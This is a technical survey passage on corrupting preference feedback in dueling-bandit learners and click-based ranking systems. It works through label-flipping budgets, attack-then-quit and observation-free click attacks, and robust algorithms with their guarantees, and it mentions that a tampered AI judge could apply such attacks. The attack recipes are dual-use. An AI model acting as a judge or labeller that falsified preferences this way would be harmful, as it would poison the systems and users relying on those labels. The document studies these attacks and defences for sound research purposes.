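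Lyu and colleagues simulated the attack with ten arms, 500,000 rounds and α = 0.6. The target was the worst arm, which beat the best one only 5% of the time without corruption. The attacker raised that to 95%. As predicted, the number of flips grew logarithmically with the number of rounds. The learner's regret, which here adds one for each compared arm that isn't the true best, rose by about two per round, so nearly every comparison left out the best arm.

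They then varied one setting at a time. Forcing a higher win rate lowered the number of flips, and adding arms or raising α increased it. The preferences were synthetic and they ran each of these settings only three times, so the simulations support the trends in the theorems but give little evidence of how many flips an attack on a real system would need.

### A worked example

Take K = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and α = 1. The target honestly beats each rival 30% of the time, and the attacker forces this to 75%. The theorem also needs δ₂, the permitted probability that a given rival is still in the pool after its quota of meetings with the target. With δ₂ = 0.01, the quota is

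(√(α ln T) + √(½ ln(1/δ₂)))² / (0.75 − 0.5)² = (3.717 + 1.517)² / 0.0625 ≈ 438.4

or 439 meetings after rounding up. Nine rivals make 3,951 meetings in all.

The number of flips depends on how the attacker reaches 75%. The cheapest way is to flip only the target's losses. This requires an extra 45 wins per 100 meetings, so 3,951 meetings take about 1,778 flips. The attacker would flip 64.3% of the losses, and would need to know the true win rate of 30% to work out that figure. The rule as Lyu and colleagues state it avoids this requirement but wastes some flips, because the coin sometimes turns an honest win into a loss. It reverses 60% of the labels, or about 2,371. (Their own cost formula multiplies the 3,951 meetings by 0.643, which is the chance of a flip once the target has lost rather than the chance of a flip per meeting. The order K ln T is the same either way.)

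With nine rivals, the probability that at least one exceeds its quota is at most 9%. The guarantee on the other pairs can also fail, with a probability δ₁ that the analyst chooses. Setting δ₁ to 1% keeps the total probability of failure to at most 10%, but the theorem then places no limit on what RUCB does in the first 30,000 rounds. After that, RUCB compares each of the 36 pairs without the target at most 884 times, or about 31,800 times in all. Subtracting the first 30,000 rounds, these comparisons and the 3,951 between the target and its rivals leaves at least 934,000 rounds in which RUCB compares the target with itself.

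So fewer than 1,800 flips can decide a run of a million rounds, a rate of 0.18%. The attack is less subtle than that rate suggests, because most rounds compare the target with itself and have no label worth flipping. The attacker falsifies 45% of the labels on comparisons between the target and its rivals.

The quota is also higher than usually needed. A rival with a 25% record typically drops out after about 221 meetings, even at the end of the run, which would bring the total down to around 900 flips. Extending the run to 100 million rounds raises the quota only from 439 to 540 and the flips from 1,778 to 2,187.

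A bolder attacker needs fewer flips. At higher forced win rates, the attacker falsifies a larger share of labels, but RUCB drops the rivals so much sooner that the total falls:

| Forced win rate | Meetings per rival | Meetings in all | Flips, losses only | Flips, rule as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,740 | 24,660 | 7,398 | 13,316 |
| 75% | 439 | 3,951 | 1,778 | 2,371 |
| 90% | 172 | 1,548 | 929 | 1,022 |
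| 100% | 110 | 990 | 693 | 693 |

The last row shows the simplest attack, in which the target never loses. The attacker doesn't need to randomize or know the true win rates. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) includes an attack of this kind among its tests, with one arm winning every comparison until the budget runs out. An attacker might still prefer a win rate of 75% or 90%, since a perfect record over 990 comparisons would look odd to anyone who checked.

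### Where the attack becomes expensive or fails

These small numbers assume that the attacker can intercept every meeting between the target and a rival. A platform or a tampered AI judge could do this, but one annotator among many couldn't. If the attacker handles a random half of those meetings and flips every loss among them, the target's recorded win rate is 65%, the quota rises to 1,218 meetings per rival, and the attack takes about 3,800 flips instead of 693. If the attacker handles less than two sevenths of the meetings (about 29%), the target's win rate stays below half and the attack fails, no matter how long it goes on. One dishonest annotator among 20 would raise the win rate only from 30% to 33.5%. If the target is nearly as good as its rivals and would win 45% of its meetings without the attack, the attacker has to handle just over 9% of them.

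The attacker also has to corrupt labels from the target's comparisons with every rival. If the attacker leaves the labels for one rival alone, the target keeps a losing record against that rival and eventually drops out of the pool.

The attacker has to keep intervening even after RUCB has settled on the target. The margins grow slowly with ln t, so RUCB occasionally tests a rival again. With a forced rate of 75%, each rival needs about 11 more meetings every time the length of the run doubles. The attacker needs only a few flips to falsify these, but if it stops, RUCB can recover once the first rival returns. That rival wins 70% of its honest meetings with the target, and each win raises its upper bound, which leads RUCB to test it again. If the attacker stopped at around round one million, roughly 900 honest meetings with a single rival would be enough to remove the target from the pool.

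The small number of flips also depends on the learner comparing the target with itself. Many services have little reason to do this, because it would mean showing a user the same summary twice. Some dueling bandits don't need it either. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) measures weak regret, which counts a loss only when neither of the two arms is the best, so a learner can keep comparing its favourite with other arms without incurring regret if that favourite is the best arm. Against such a learner, the attacker would have to keep flipping labels for the whole run. The target would lose 70% of its comparisons without flips, so raising its win rate to 50% would require flipping one comparison in five. Over a million rounds that is about 200,000 flips, more than a hundred times the 1,778 in the worked example.

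Ten arms is also a small number. The number of flips the attack needs rises only in proportion to the number of rivals, but the limit on comparisons among the other arms rises with the square of that number. With 50 arms and the same settings, that limit exceeds a million, so the theorem no longer guarantees that RUCB will settle on the target within the run, though the attack might still succeed.

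RUCB's guarantees also assume that each arm's true win rates stay constant, which is reasonable for a fixed set of search-ranking methods. If the arms change during the run, as they would if someone kept retraining the summarisers, an arm's old record may not describe its current version, and the argument that a rival stays out of the pool no longer holds.

RUCB has no defence against false labels. It keeps a separate tally for each pair and doesn't check whether the tallies are consistent with each other, although the simplest version of the attack can make them visibly inconsistent. Suppose the attacker makes the target beat both A and C 75% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target that beats A 75% of the time should beat C 87.5% of the time. Lyu and colleagues propose a modified version, AA-RUCB, which widens the confidence bounds to allow for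 a known maximum number of flips.

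## What robust dueling-bandit algorithms guarantee

The attack on RUCB works because a few hundred false labels can push the best arm out of the pool of candidates, and RUCB then rarely tests that arm again. Several other algorithms limit the effect of each false label. Some require stronger evidence before they drop an arm, some never drop an arm, and one gives less weight to labels that could change its estimates a lot. Their theorems give similar guarantees that regret is at most what it would be without an attack, plus some multiple of the corruption budget C. The protection this offers depends on the size of the multiple, what C measures and when the attacker acts.

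### Wider confidence bounds

AA-RUCB differs from RUCB in a single line. An attacker with A flips can change the recorded win rate of a pair that has met N times by at most A/N. To allow for this, Lyu and colleagues add an extra margin to every upper confidence bound:

α × A × √(ln t) / (K² × N)

The learner therefore needs to see a worse record before it removes an arm from the pool. Against post-action attackers, the theorem guarantees that the learner plays arms other than the best at most about K² ln T + A√(ln T) times, where A is the number of labels actually flipped. The learner has to know A, or an upper bound on it, in advance.

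This guarantee is of no practical use with ten arms. The extra margin stays below A/N, the shift that A flips on one pair could cause, until α√(ln t) reaches K². The proof therefore applies only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds, and the bound counts every earlier round as a possible loss. With ten arms and α = 0.6, the values in Lyu and colleagues' simulations, this threshold is e^27,778 rounds. After half a million rounds, the extra margin is only about 2% of A/N.

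The attack from the worked example can still succeed within the budget that AA-RUCB allows for. For example, the learner might allow for 2,000 flips with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 1. If the attacker makes the target win every comparison, a rival leaves the pool after at most 272 losses to it. Removing all nine rivals therefore takes at most 2,448 comparisons. The target would lose 70% of these without the attack, so the attacker needs about 1,700 flips. But in Lyu and colleagues' simulations, AA-RUCB's regret stayed well below the worst case with budgets of up to about 35,000 flips in half a million rounds, so the algorithm may cope with some attacks that its theorem doesn't cover.

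### Algorithms that never drop an arm

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, aim to avoid both dropping arms and choosing pairs predictably, since attackers can exploit either. They show that RUCB and a similar algorithm can incur regret proportional to T after corruption of only about (log T)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the best arm's smallest advantage over any other arm.

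The Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR) algorithm keeps one arm as its current favourite and compares it with a randomly drawn arm in every round. The chance of drawing an arm is inversely proportional to the square of its estimated disadvantage, so the learner draws an arm that seems 0.1 worse 16 times as often as one that seems 0.4 worse. The drawn arm replaces the favourite whenever it has won most of the comparisons between them. The learner works in epochs of increasing length and estimates the disadvantages only from the latest epoch, which limits how long false labels can distort the sampling. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad, the learner will eventually draw it again, and it can become the favourite again.

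With high probability, WIWR's regret is at most of the order

K²C/Δ_min + Σ (K²/Δ²) log(K/Δ) + Σ (log T)/Δ

where each sum runs over the losing arms. The attacker sees the outcomes of all possible duels in a round and reverses some before the learner picks a pair. C counts the reversed outcomes that involve the best arm, whether or not the learner plays those duels, and corruption of all other duels adds nothing to the bound. The learner doesn't need to know C. The multiple of C is large, though: with ten arms and Δ_min = 0.2, it is 500 even before hidden constants.

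Saha and Gaillard reduce the multiple to 2 with their Versatile-DB algorithm. They treat a duel as a game between two players, each running an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each player picks an arm and gets a loss of 1 if the other player's arm wins. A player sees the loss only for the arm it picked, so it divides that loss by the probability of picking the arm. A loss on an arm picked 1% of the time therefore counts as 100, which makes each arm's total loss correct on average. The player becomes less likely to pick arms with higher totals, but no arm's probability reaches zero.

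The bound on expected regret follows in two steps. The bandit algorithm guarantees low regret against whatever losses it receives, including corrupted ones, and corruption of size C can make the regret measured from those losses differ from the true regret by at most C. This difference enters the proof twice, which gives

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δ + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C

C again covers every duel involving the best arm, played or not, and the learner doesn't need to know C. The proof treats the corrupted outcomes as settled before the learner draws its pair, so this too is a guarantee against pre-action attackers. In Saha and Gaillard's simulations with 20% or 40% of labels flipped at random, every algorithm did worse than without the flips, and Versatile-DB generally had the lowest regret. Because the flips were random, the simulations don't show how Versatile-DB handles an attacker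 who chooses them.

Versatile-DB is a "best-of-both-worlds" algorithm. Its regret grows logarithmically when preferences are fixed and stays below 4√(KT) + 1 when they change arbitrarily, and it doesn't need to be told which case applies. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* extends this to contests among m arms by filling the m places with copies of just two arms and passing the result to Versatile-DB. Its guarantees contain no separate term for C and assume that the preferences for every round are set in advance, so they don't cover an attacker who sees the pair before acting. The copies also make each label less informative, because a winning copy may have beaten only another copy of the same arm. With four places, an arm that wins 70% of ordinary duels wins only 63% of contests, so an attacker could hide its advantage by flipping 13% of the results instead of 20%.

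The same paper has a second algorithm, which looks for the arm with the best average win rate against all opponents. It starts by assuming that preferences are fixed, and switches permanently to a slower, more cautious method if the results deviate from that assumption. An attacker might be able to trigger the switch deliberately. After the switch, the algorithm guarantees only that regret is at most on the order of T^(2/3), even if every later label is uncorrupted.

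### Less weight for labels in unexplored directions

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* also considers post-action attackers, and C counts actual flips. Its algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), describes each option by d features instead of keeping a tally for every pair. An option's hidden score is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner must estimate the weight vector θ. Options can change from round to round, which makes this setting closer to a language model answering different prompts.

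Let φ be the difference between the two options' features, and let o be 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. Without protection, the learner would choose the θ that solves

λθ + Σ (σ(φ·θ) − o) φ = 0

where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. Flipping one label changes o by 1, so it adds or removes one whole φ in this sum. The effect on the estimate depends on how much other evidence the learner has in that direction. If it has already compared many pairs that differ in the same features, one more label hardly matters. If it has compared none, a single label can move the estimate a long way.

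RCDB measures this with a quantity u, the learner's uncertainty about the pair. It keeps a matrix Σ_t that starts at λ times the identity and gains wκφφᵀ after each comparison. Here w is the weight of the comparison, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. The uncertainty is u = √(φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ), which is large in directions with little evidence. The learner multiplies each comparison's term in the equation for θ by the weight

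w = min(1, α/u)

so w × u is never more than α. One flip can then shift the estimate by at most α, measured on the scale set by Σ_t, and C flips can shift it by at most αC. RCDB sets α = √d/(C√κ), which makes αC equal to √(d/κ). Ordinary random noise already causes an error of about this size, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the learner needs hardly any extra allowance for the attacker.

The regret bound comes from adding up the uncertainties. Regret in a round is at most 2βu, where β, the allowed error in the estimate, is about √(d/κ). Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, which limits the sum of wκu² over the whole run to about 2d log T. The rounds then split into two groups:

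- In rounds with full weight, w = 1 and the sum of u² is at most about d/κ. There are at most T such rounds, so the sum of u is at most about √(dT/κ). Multiplying by β gives d√T/κ.
- In rounds with reduced weight, wu = α, so u = wu²/α. The sum of u is therefore at most about d/(κα), and multiplying by β gives dC/κ.

Total regret is thus at most about (d√T + dC)/κ, apart from logarithmic factors.

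The second term arises because the learner gives uncertain labels less weight. With d = 5, C = 100 and κ ≈ 0.018 (the value for hidden scores like those in the paper's experiments), α is about 0.17, and the first label in an untested direction has uncertainty 2 and weight 0.08. If each comparison involves one direction and φ has length 1, the learner needs about 3,700 comparisons in that direction before labels there get full weight. Uncertainty also stays high for longer, so RCDB keeps choosing such pairs, which gives honest labellers more chances to correct a wrong estimate. The learner uses the same weighting rule when there is no attacker.

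RCDB sets α from C, so the learner has to know C or guess a limit. If the guess is too high, the bound includes d times the guess rather than the actual number of flips. If it is too low, the theorem gives only the trivial bound that regret is at most a multiple of T. A guess of √T keeps the bound for honest runs at about d√T. The paper cites a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that no algorithm can do much better against a post-action attacker, because one with near-optimal regret in honest runs can't guarantee sublinear regret once C reaches the order of √T.

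The value of κ also matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the curve is almost flat where one option is nearly certain to win, so κ falls exponentially as the range of scores widens. A second version of the algorithm, RCDB-S, uses the local slope instead and removes κ from the √T term. It can't remove κ from the corruption term, because an attacker can concentrate flips on comparisons where the curve is flattest.

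In the paper's simulations, RCDB chose among 32 options with five features for 2,000 rounds, and the attacker could flip 45 labels. There were four attacks: flipping the first 45 labels, flipping labels at random, flipping only labels that agreed with the true preference, and making one poor option win every comparison. Averaged over ten runs, RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under every attack, even though their settings were tuned to each attack and RCDB's depended only on the budget C. When the number of early flips rose from 20 to 200, RCDB's regret grew roughly linearly, as the theorem predicts. These results support the weighting method, but RCDB was given the budget, and none of the attacks used the learner's current estimates or weights. An attacker who used them might do more damage.

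### An attacker who hides the best arm

No algorithm can improve on the order of RCDB's bound in the worst case. To prove this for the part of the bound that depends on C, the paper uses an attacker who makes labels uninformative instead of promoting a target. The best of the d arms has a score of 1/4 and wins 75% of its duels, while the others all have a score of 0 and are evenly matched. The first C times the learner plays the best arm against another, the attacker replaces the label with a coin toss, so all the arms look the same until the attacker has used all C corruptions.

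With d = 10 arms and a corruption budget of C = 100, the first 250 duels have 500 places, so at most five arms can have appeared 100 or more times. If the best arm is one of the others, the learner has seen only coin tosses in that arm's duels. The other arms, whose score is 1/4 lower, have filled more than 400 places, so regret is already above 100. This loss grows in proportion to dC. The attacker needs fewer than C flips, because half of the coin tosses agree with the honest label.

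This attacker knows which arm is best and counts its own interventions, but it ignores the learner's estimates and history, so it follows a fixed rule with a stopping point. RCDB's upper bound covers attackers who use everything they can observe. The two bounds match up to logarithmic factors and constants, so in this worst case an adaptive attacker can't do a higher order of damage per flip than a fixed-rule attacker. Adaptivity could still help the attacker against a particular learner or in an easier problem.

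### Errors that fade with practice

Human labellers often improve as they become familiar with a task. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask whether this makes learning easier than when an attacker corrupts the labels. In their model, options are points in a continuous d-dimensional space. An error shifts the perceived difference between two scores instead of flipping the label, and the largest possible shift in round t is proportional to t^(ρ−1). With ρ = 0.5, the limit in round 10,000 is a hundredth of the limit in round 1. Within that limit, the errors can depend on the pair and the history in any way.

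Fading errors don't reduce the order of the worst-case regret. Cheng and colleagues prove that any learner can have regret of at least the order of d × max(√T, T^ρ), even when given ρ. Since T^ρ is the order of the total error, this bound resembles those for unrestricted corruption, although the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when given ρ. It moves its current choice a little after each label, taking smaller steps when the expected error is larger. In simulations with 100,000 rounds, its regret grew at the predicted rate or more slowly.

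Smaller steps reduce the effect of honest labels as well as false ones. When the amount of corruption is unknown, RoSMID can use a step size proportional to T^(−a), where T is the number of rounds and a is between 0.5 and 1. Setting a = 0.5 guarantees sublinear regret if total corruption is below the order of T^0.75, and a = 0.8 raises that limit to T^0.9. But Cheng and colleagues prove that, with this step size, regret is at least of the order of T^a on some problems without any corruption. Over a million rounds, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the tolerated corruption from about 32,000 to 250,000 and the minimum regret on those uncorrupted problems from about 1,000 to 63,000, ignoring constant factors. Guessing a higher corruption limit in RCDB has a similar effect, but on an upper bound for regret rather than a proven minimum.

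### The bounds in numbers

The five guarantees differ in more than their formulas:

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | What the budget counts | Attacker | Must the learner know the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-RUCB | K² log T + A√(log T), after a very long start | Flipped labels | Post-action | Yes |
| WIWR | K²C/Δ_min + Σ (K²/Δ²) log(K/Δ) + Σ (log T)/Δ | Reversed duels of the best arm, played or not | Pre-action | No |
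| Versatile-DB | Σ (log T)/Δ + C | Reversed duels of the best arm, played or not | Pre-action | No |
| RCDB | (d√T + dC)/κ | Flipped labels | Post-action | Yes, or guess a limit |
| RoSMID | d × max(√T, T^ρ) | Total shift in score differences, fading over time | Post-action | Yes, through ρ |

This numerical comparison uses ten arms and a million rounds. The best arm beats each of the others 70% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. A learner that never plays the best arm has a regret of 200,000. RCDB treats each arm as a separate feature, which gives d = 10 and κ ≈ 0.13, and its regret is converted to the same scale.

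| Algorithm | C = 0 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile-DB, all constants included | 3,100 | 3,300 | 5,100 | 23,100 |
| RCDB, constants and logarithms left out | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,000 | 99,000 |
| WIWR, constants left out | 44,000 | 69,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| AA-RUCB | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Only the first row gives a useful guarantee. With the constants from its proof, RCDB's bound at C = 0 is nearly three times the largest possible regret. At a 5% failure probability, WIWR's first epoch would last about 1.28 million rounds, so the run would end while the learner was still drawing challengers uniformly. These figures describe only what the theorems guarantee, and the algorithms may perform much better. The columns also don't describe the same attack in every row, since Versatile-DB's budget of 1,000 includes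 prepared flips that the learner never sees.

### Why cheap attacks still work

Fewer than 2,000 flipped labels can make RUCB favour the wrong arm for almost a million rounds. Corruption adds only 2C to Versatile-DB's regret, but Versatile-DB also has logarithmic regret, so a post-action attacker can steer it in the same way, by flipping every label in which the target loses to another arm.

Because the target now appears to win every comparison, Saha and Gaillard's theorem bounds Versatile-DB's expected regret against the target at about 1,300 over a million rounds. Each comparison between the target and a rival adds 0.25 to this regret, so there are at most about 5,100 such comparisons on average. Without corruption, the target would lose 70% of them, so about 3,600 label flips are enough on average. In nearly all the other rounds, the learner compares the target with itself, so its true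 regret is close to the maximum of 200,000.

The theorem still holds, because its C is much larger than 3,600. To get the same effect, a pre-action attacker would have to make the target beat the best arm in every round, including the many rounds in which the learner doesn't play that duel. Without corruption, the best arm would have won 70% of those duels, so C is about 700,000 and the bound is about 1.4 million, seven times the largest possible regret.

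More testing would force the attacker to flip more labels, but it also adds regret when no labels are corrupted. To withstand 1,000 flips from an attacker who can intercept every comparison, a learner has to compare any apparent winner with its rivals more than 1,000 times, even if that arm is the true winner. In the ten-arm example, each of those comparisons adds 0.1 to regret, for a total of more than 100.

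A bound that is linear in C therefore guarantees little once C is as large as the regret without an attack. For a learner with logarithmic regret, a few thousand flipped labels in a million rounds can be enough to reach that point. RCDB can tolerate more flips because its bound already allows regret of about d√T without an attack, plus about dC for the caution it applies whether or not anyone attacks.

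## False clicks in online learning to rank

To keep regret low, a learner has to stop testing weak options early, and attackers can exploit this in ranking systems as well as in dueling bandits. In online learning to rank, a search engine, shop or streaming service picks a few items from a catalogue, shows them in order, and uses the clicks to choose the next list. Click fraud is a familiar problem in these systems. In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a bot that repeatedly triggers an advert and ignores it, which makes the advert look unpopular and helps its rival.

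### How a click becomes a preference label

A click is an indirect preference label. Someone who reads down a list and clicks the third item probably preferred it to the first two, but may never have seen the fourth. To learn from clicks, the system needs a click model, which is an assumption about which items people look at. Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017) define the two most common click models in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, and caution that more clicks don't always mean more satisfied users.

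Suppose a news site has five articles, A to E. They attract 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the people who look at them, and the site shows three at a time.

In the **position-based model**, the chance that a user looks at an article depends only on its place in the list. Suppose this chance is 100% for first place, 60% for second and 30% for third, and the list A, B, C gets clicks on A in 50% of rounds, on B in 24% and on C in 9%. If the site shows C, B, A instead, C gets clicks in 30% of rounds and A in only 15%, although A is the better article. The learner corrects for this by dividing A's 15% by the 30% chance that a user looks at third place, which gives 50% again. The correction also gives more weight to false clicks low in the list. One extra click per 100 displays raises an article's estimate by 1 percentage point in first place and by 3.3 percentage points in third.

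In the **cascade model**, the user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive article and stops. With the list A, B, C, 50% of users click A, 20% skip A and click B, 9% skip both and click C, and 21% click nothing. The learner gets no information about articles below the click, or about D and E, which are not in the list.

In the cascade model, changing one click can affect several articles. Suppose a user is shown articles A, B and C and clicks A. If an attacker deletes that click, the learner infers that the user looked at all three articles and rejected them, which hurts C even if C is the article the attacker wants to promote. If the attacker moves the click to C, the learner infers that the user preferred C to both A and B.

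TopRank, an algorithm that *TopRank+* (2020) describes as sorting with noisy feedback, turns clicks into comparisons between items it has not yet ordered. Whenever a user clicks one of these items and not another, TopRank counts a win for the first over the second, even if the second was not in the list. This is fair on average because TopRank shuffles unordered items at random. But at the start of a run with 50 items, when none are ordered yet, one false click can count as 49 wins.

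### An attacker who follows every click

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes an attacker who sees each list and the honest clicks on it, and can change the clicks before they reach the learner. The attacker tries to keep an unattractive target item somewhere in the list in almost every round. The attack is adaptive because the attacker keeps a running average for each item.

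The main victim algorithms, PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB, compute an upper confidence bound for every item and show the items with the highest bounds. PBM-UCB assumes the position-based model, and CascadeUCB assumes the cascade model. For a list with K places, the attacker protects the target item and K − 1 others picked at random. It then deletes only enough clicks on the remaining items to keep their recorded click rates safely below those of the protected items. If the attacker protected only the target, the other places would always go to items whose clicks it has to delete.

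Jun and colleagues' attack on ordinary bandits could lower a reward by any amount, but here the attacker can delete at most one click each time an item appears. If the target has an unlucky run, one deletion may not push a rival far enough below it. In that case, Zuo and colleagues have the attacker keep the rival to the last threshold the attacker could meet, and lower the threshold only when one deletion is enough. They prove that the attacker can always do this, and that the unprotected items still drop out of the list.

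For long runs, the cost is at most of the order

log T × Σ (Δ_a + Δ₀)/Δ₀²

where Δ_a is the amount by which item a is more attractive than the target, Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses, and the sum runs over the other items. In the position-based model, the bound also grows with 1/κ², where κ is the chance that a user looks at the last place. With κ = 0.3, as in the news example, that multiplies it by 11. For a cascade, the attacker also moves the deleted click to a protected item further down, if there is one, so that the deletion doesn't count against that item.

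The theorems say little about runs of moderate length. With 100 items, ten places, 100,000 rounds and Δ₀ = 0.1, the bound for PBM-UCB allows the target to be missing from about 57,000 lists, even if users look at every place. The attack did better than this in experiments. Zuo and colleagues tested it over 100,000 rounds, once with 16 synthetic items and eight places, and once with 100 films from the MovieLens dataset and ten places. They compared it with a fixed rule that deletes every click on an unprotected item. Both attacks put the target in the list about equally often, but the adaptive attack cost less:

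| Click model | Saving on synthetic items | Saving on MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 50% | 40% |
| Cascade | About 30% | More than 50% |

In these tests, tracking the averages reduced the cost by about 30% to just over 50%, but the fixed rule also succeeded without them.

Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It deletes a click on an unprotected item with a probability that depends on the item's estimated lead over the target. If an item attracts 50% of users and the target 10%, the attacker deletes at least 80% of the item's clicks. The attack misleads any learner for which the number of rounds with wrong items grows only logarithmically, but it has to change more clicks than an attack designed for one algorithm.

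### Attacks that stop once the order is fixed

Some learners make permanent decisions, so an attacker can stop as soon as the learner has made the wrong one. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) exploit this in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*. Their attack-then-quit strategy adds a click to the target whenever it appears, deletes every other click, and stops after a set number of rounds. The attacker can see the honest clicks but doesn't use them, so the strategy is a fixed rule with a stopping time. The attacker aims to rank the target first, which is harder than getting it somewhere in the list.

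One algorithm vulnerable to false clicks is BatchRank, introduced by Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues. It starts with all items in one batch and shows each equally often, in random positions. At the end of each stage, it computes confidence bounds for every item. If the lower bounds of some items are above the upper bounds of all the rest, it permanently splits the batch in two and ranks every item in the better batch above every item in the other.

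With 50 items, five places and a planned run of 100,000 rounds, BatchRank's first stage shows each item 185 times, which takes 1,850 rounds. Under attack, the target gets a click on all 185 displays and the other items get none. The target's lower bound is then about 90% and the others' upper bounds are about 10%, so BatchRank gives the target a batch of its own in first place. It never compares the target with another item again, so honest clicks can't bring it down. In the cascade model, where each round has at most one honest click to delete, the attack takes at most 1,850 deletions and 185 additions. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a much looser limit of 16L log T rounds, where L is the number of items, with up to K changes in each, or about 46,000 changes in this example.

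After the split, BatchRank sorts the other 49 items using only honest clicks, so someone checking that part of the ranking would find nothing wrong.

Attacking TopRank takes even fewer false clicks. TopRank permanently ranks one item above another once the first is far enough ahead in wins, and it stops comparing them as soon as they belong to different groups. With the same 50 items and 100,000 rounds, 29 wins and no losses are enough. One click on the target counts as a win over every other item, so 29 clicks put it ahead of all 49. The target appears in one list in ten at first, so getting those 29 clicks takes about 290 rounds on average. In the cascade model, the attacker changes at most about 320 clicks in that time.

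The attack's effect depends heavily on its timing. BatchRank starts each stage with new counts, so if the attacker stops before the first split, the false clicks have little lasting effect. Each stage is also four times as long as the one before, so a late attack needs many more false clicks. Splits are permanent whether honest or false clicks caused them, so once honest clicks have put the target in a lower batch, no number of false clicks can bring it to first place.

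Wang and colleagues tested their attacks with 50 items and five places, on synthetic data and on MovieLens, averaging over ten runs. Attack-then-quit put the target first in nearly every round against both BatchRank and TopRank. Against UCB rankers, they also tried simpler attacks that either deleted all clicks on other items or added clicks to the target for the first 2,000 rounds. Neither kept the target in first place. UCB rankers never rule an item out for good. As an item's confidence bound grows, the learner eventually shows it again, and honest clicks can restore its rank.

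Their second attack changes the list the user sees, for example through a malicious browser extension, and leaves the clicks alone. It replaces the target's rivals with dull items that the attacker added to the catalogue, and the learner counts the users' lack of interest against the rivals. This works on any ranker that shows the best list in almost every round. However, it isn't a label flip, because it changes the items being compared.

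### An attack that follows a timetable

Attackers who control the start of the run can also mislead UCB rankers and then leave. The attack in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, by Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), needs no access to other users' clicks. The attackers see only the lists shown to them and work out beforehand how long each phase must last.

To do this, they have to know the length of the run, the number of items and positions, and the parameter α that determines how much the learner explores. They also need a number w lower than both 1/K and the attraction rate of every item they want in the list. For the position-based model, they also need to know how likely users are to look at each position.

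The test against CascadeUCB1, the standard version of CascadeUCB, had ten films from MovieLens, three places, 500,000 rounds and α = 1.5. The most attractive film had a rate of 33.6% and the least attractive 8.2%. The attackers wanted the list to contain the films ranked fourth, seventh and tenth, and set w to 8%. The attack has three phases:

1. **No clicks, for 10,260 rounds.** When nobody clicks anything, the learner shows all the films in rotation, and each gets 3,078 displays without a click. Its upper bound is then √(α log T / 3,078), or just under 8%. The formula uses the final round T, so a film with no clicks stays below 8% until the end of the run.
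2. **Clicks on the chosen films, for 1,005 rounds.** The attackers take the three films in turn and click only the current one whenever it appears, for 335 rounds per film. This raises the recorded rate of all three to at least 8%.
3. **No more false clicks.** The learner now shows only the three chosen films. Honest users click them more than 8% of the time, which is enough to keep their bounds above those of the other seven. Since users never see the other films, they can't correct the false impression.

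Withholding all clicks in the first phase makes the learner test every item thoroughly while the attackers control the results. Attack-then-quit instead favours the target from the beginning, so the learner tests the other items less and their bounds remain wide.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that each chosen item appears in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, with probability at least 1 − K/T against CascadeUCB1 and 1 − 2K/T against PBM-UCB. They averaged their measurements over 50 runs:

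| Attack on CascadeUCB1 | Manipulations | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 |
| Attack-then-quit | 11,265 | 15,090 |
| Zuo and colleagues' adaptive attack | 2,927 | 145,700 |
| Observation-free attack | 11,265 | 147,300 |

Against PBM-UCB, the observation-free attack used 12,811 manipulations and the adaptive attack used 3,432, again with similar regret. The same attack schedule also worked against two other cascade algorithms that no theorem covers.

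The observation-free attack therefore appears to need nearly four times as much manipulation as the adaptive attack, but the two totals measure different things. The observation-free total includes every round that the attackers control, even if an honest user would not have clicked anything either. Given the films' attraction rates, honest users would have clicked in only about 37% of the rounds in the first phase, so the observation-free attack changes the record in roughly 4,600 rounds. If the adaptive total counts only changed clicks, as Zuo and colleagues' definition of cost implies, the ratio is closer to 1.6.

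The attackers must also control all the feedback for the first 11,265 rounds, or 2.3% of the run, which the adaptive attacker does not need to do. If honest users took part in those rounds, the other films would get some clicks and the argument that their bounds stay below 8% would fail. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that groups of ordinary people could use the method to promote unattractive but socially useful content. These groups would probably have to find a newly launched service and outnumber everyone else on it.

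The attack takes many more rounds when the target is less attractive or the catalogue is larger. Halving w to 4% makes the first phase last about 41,000 rounds. With 100 films instead of ten, it would last 102,600 rounds.

### The three attacks side by side

| | Adaptive attack (Zuo and colleagues) | Attack-then-quit (Wang and colleagues) | Observation-free attack (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) |
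|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker uses** | Every list and every honest click | Every list until the attack stops | Every list until the attack stops, plus the length of the run and the learner's settings |
| **Feedback changed** | Some clicks on unprotected items, throughout the run | All clicks until the learner fixes the order | All clicks in the first two phases |
| **Works against** | UCB rankers; a costlier version works against any learner with few wrong lists | BatchRank and TopRank | UCB rankers |
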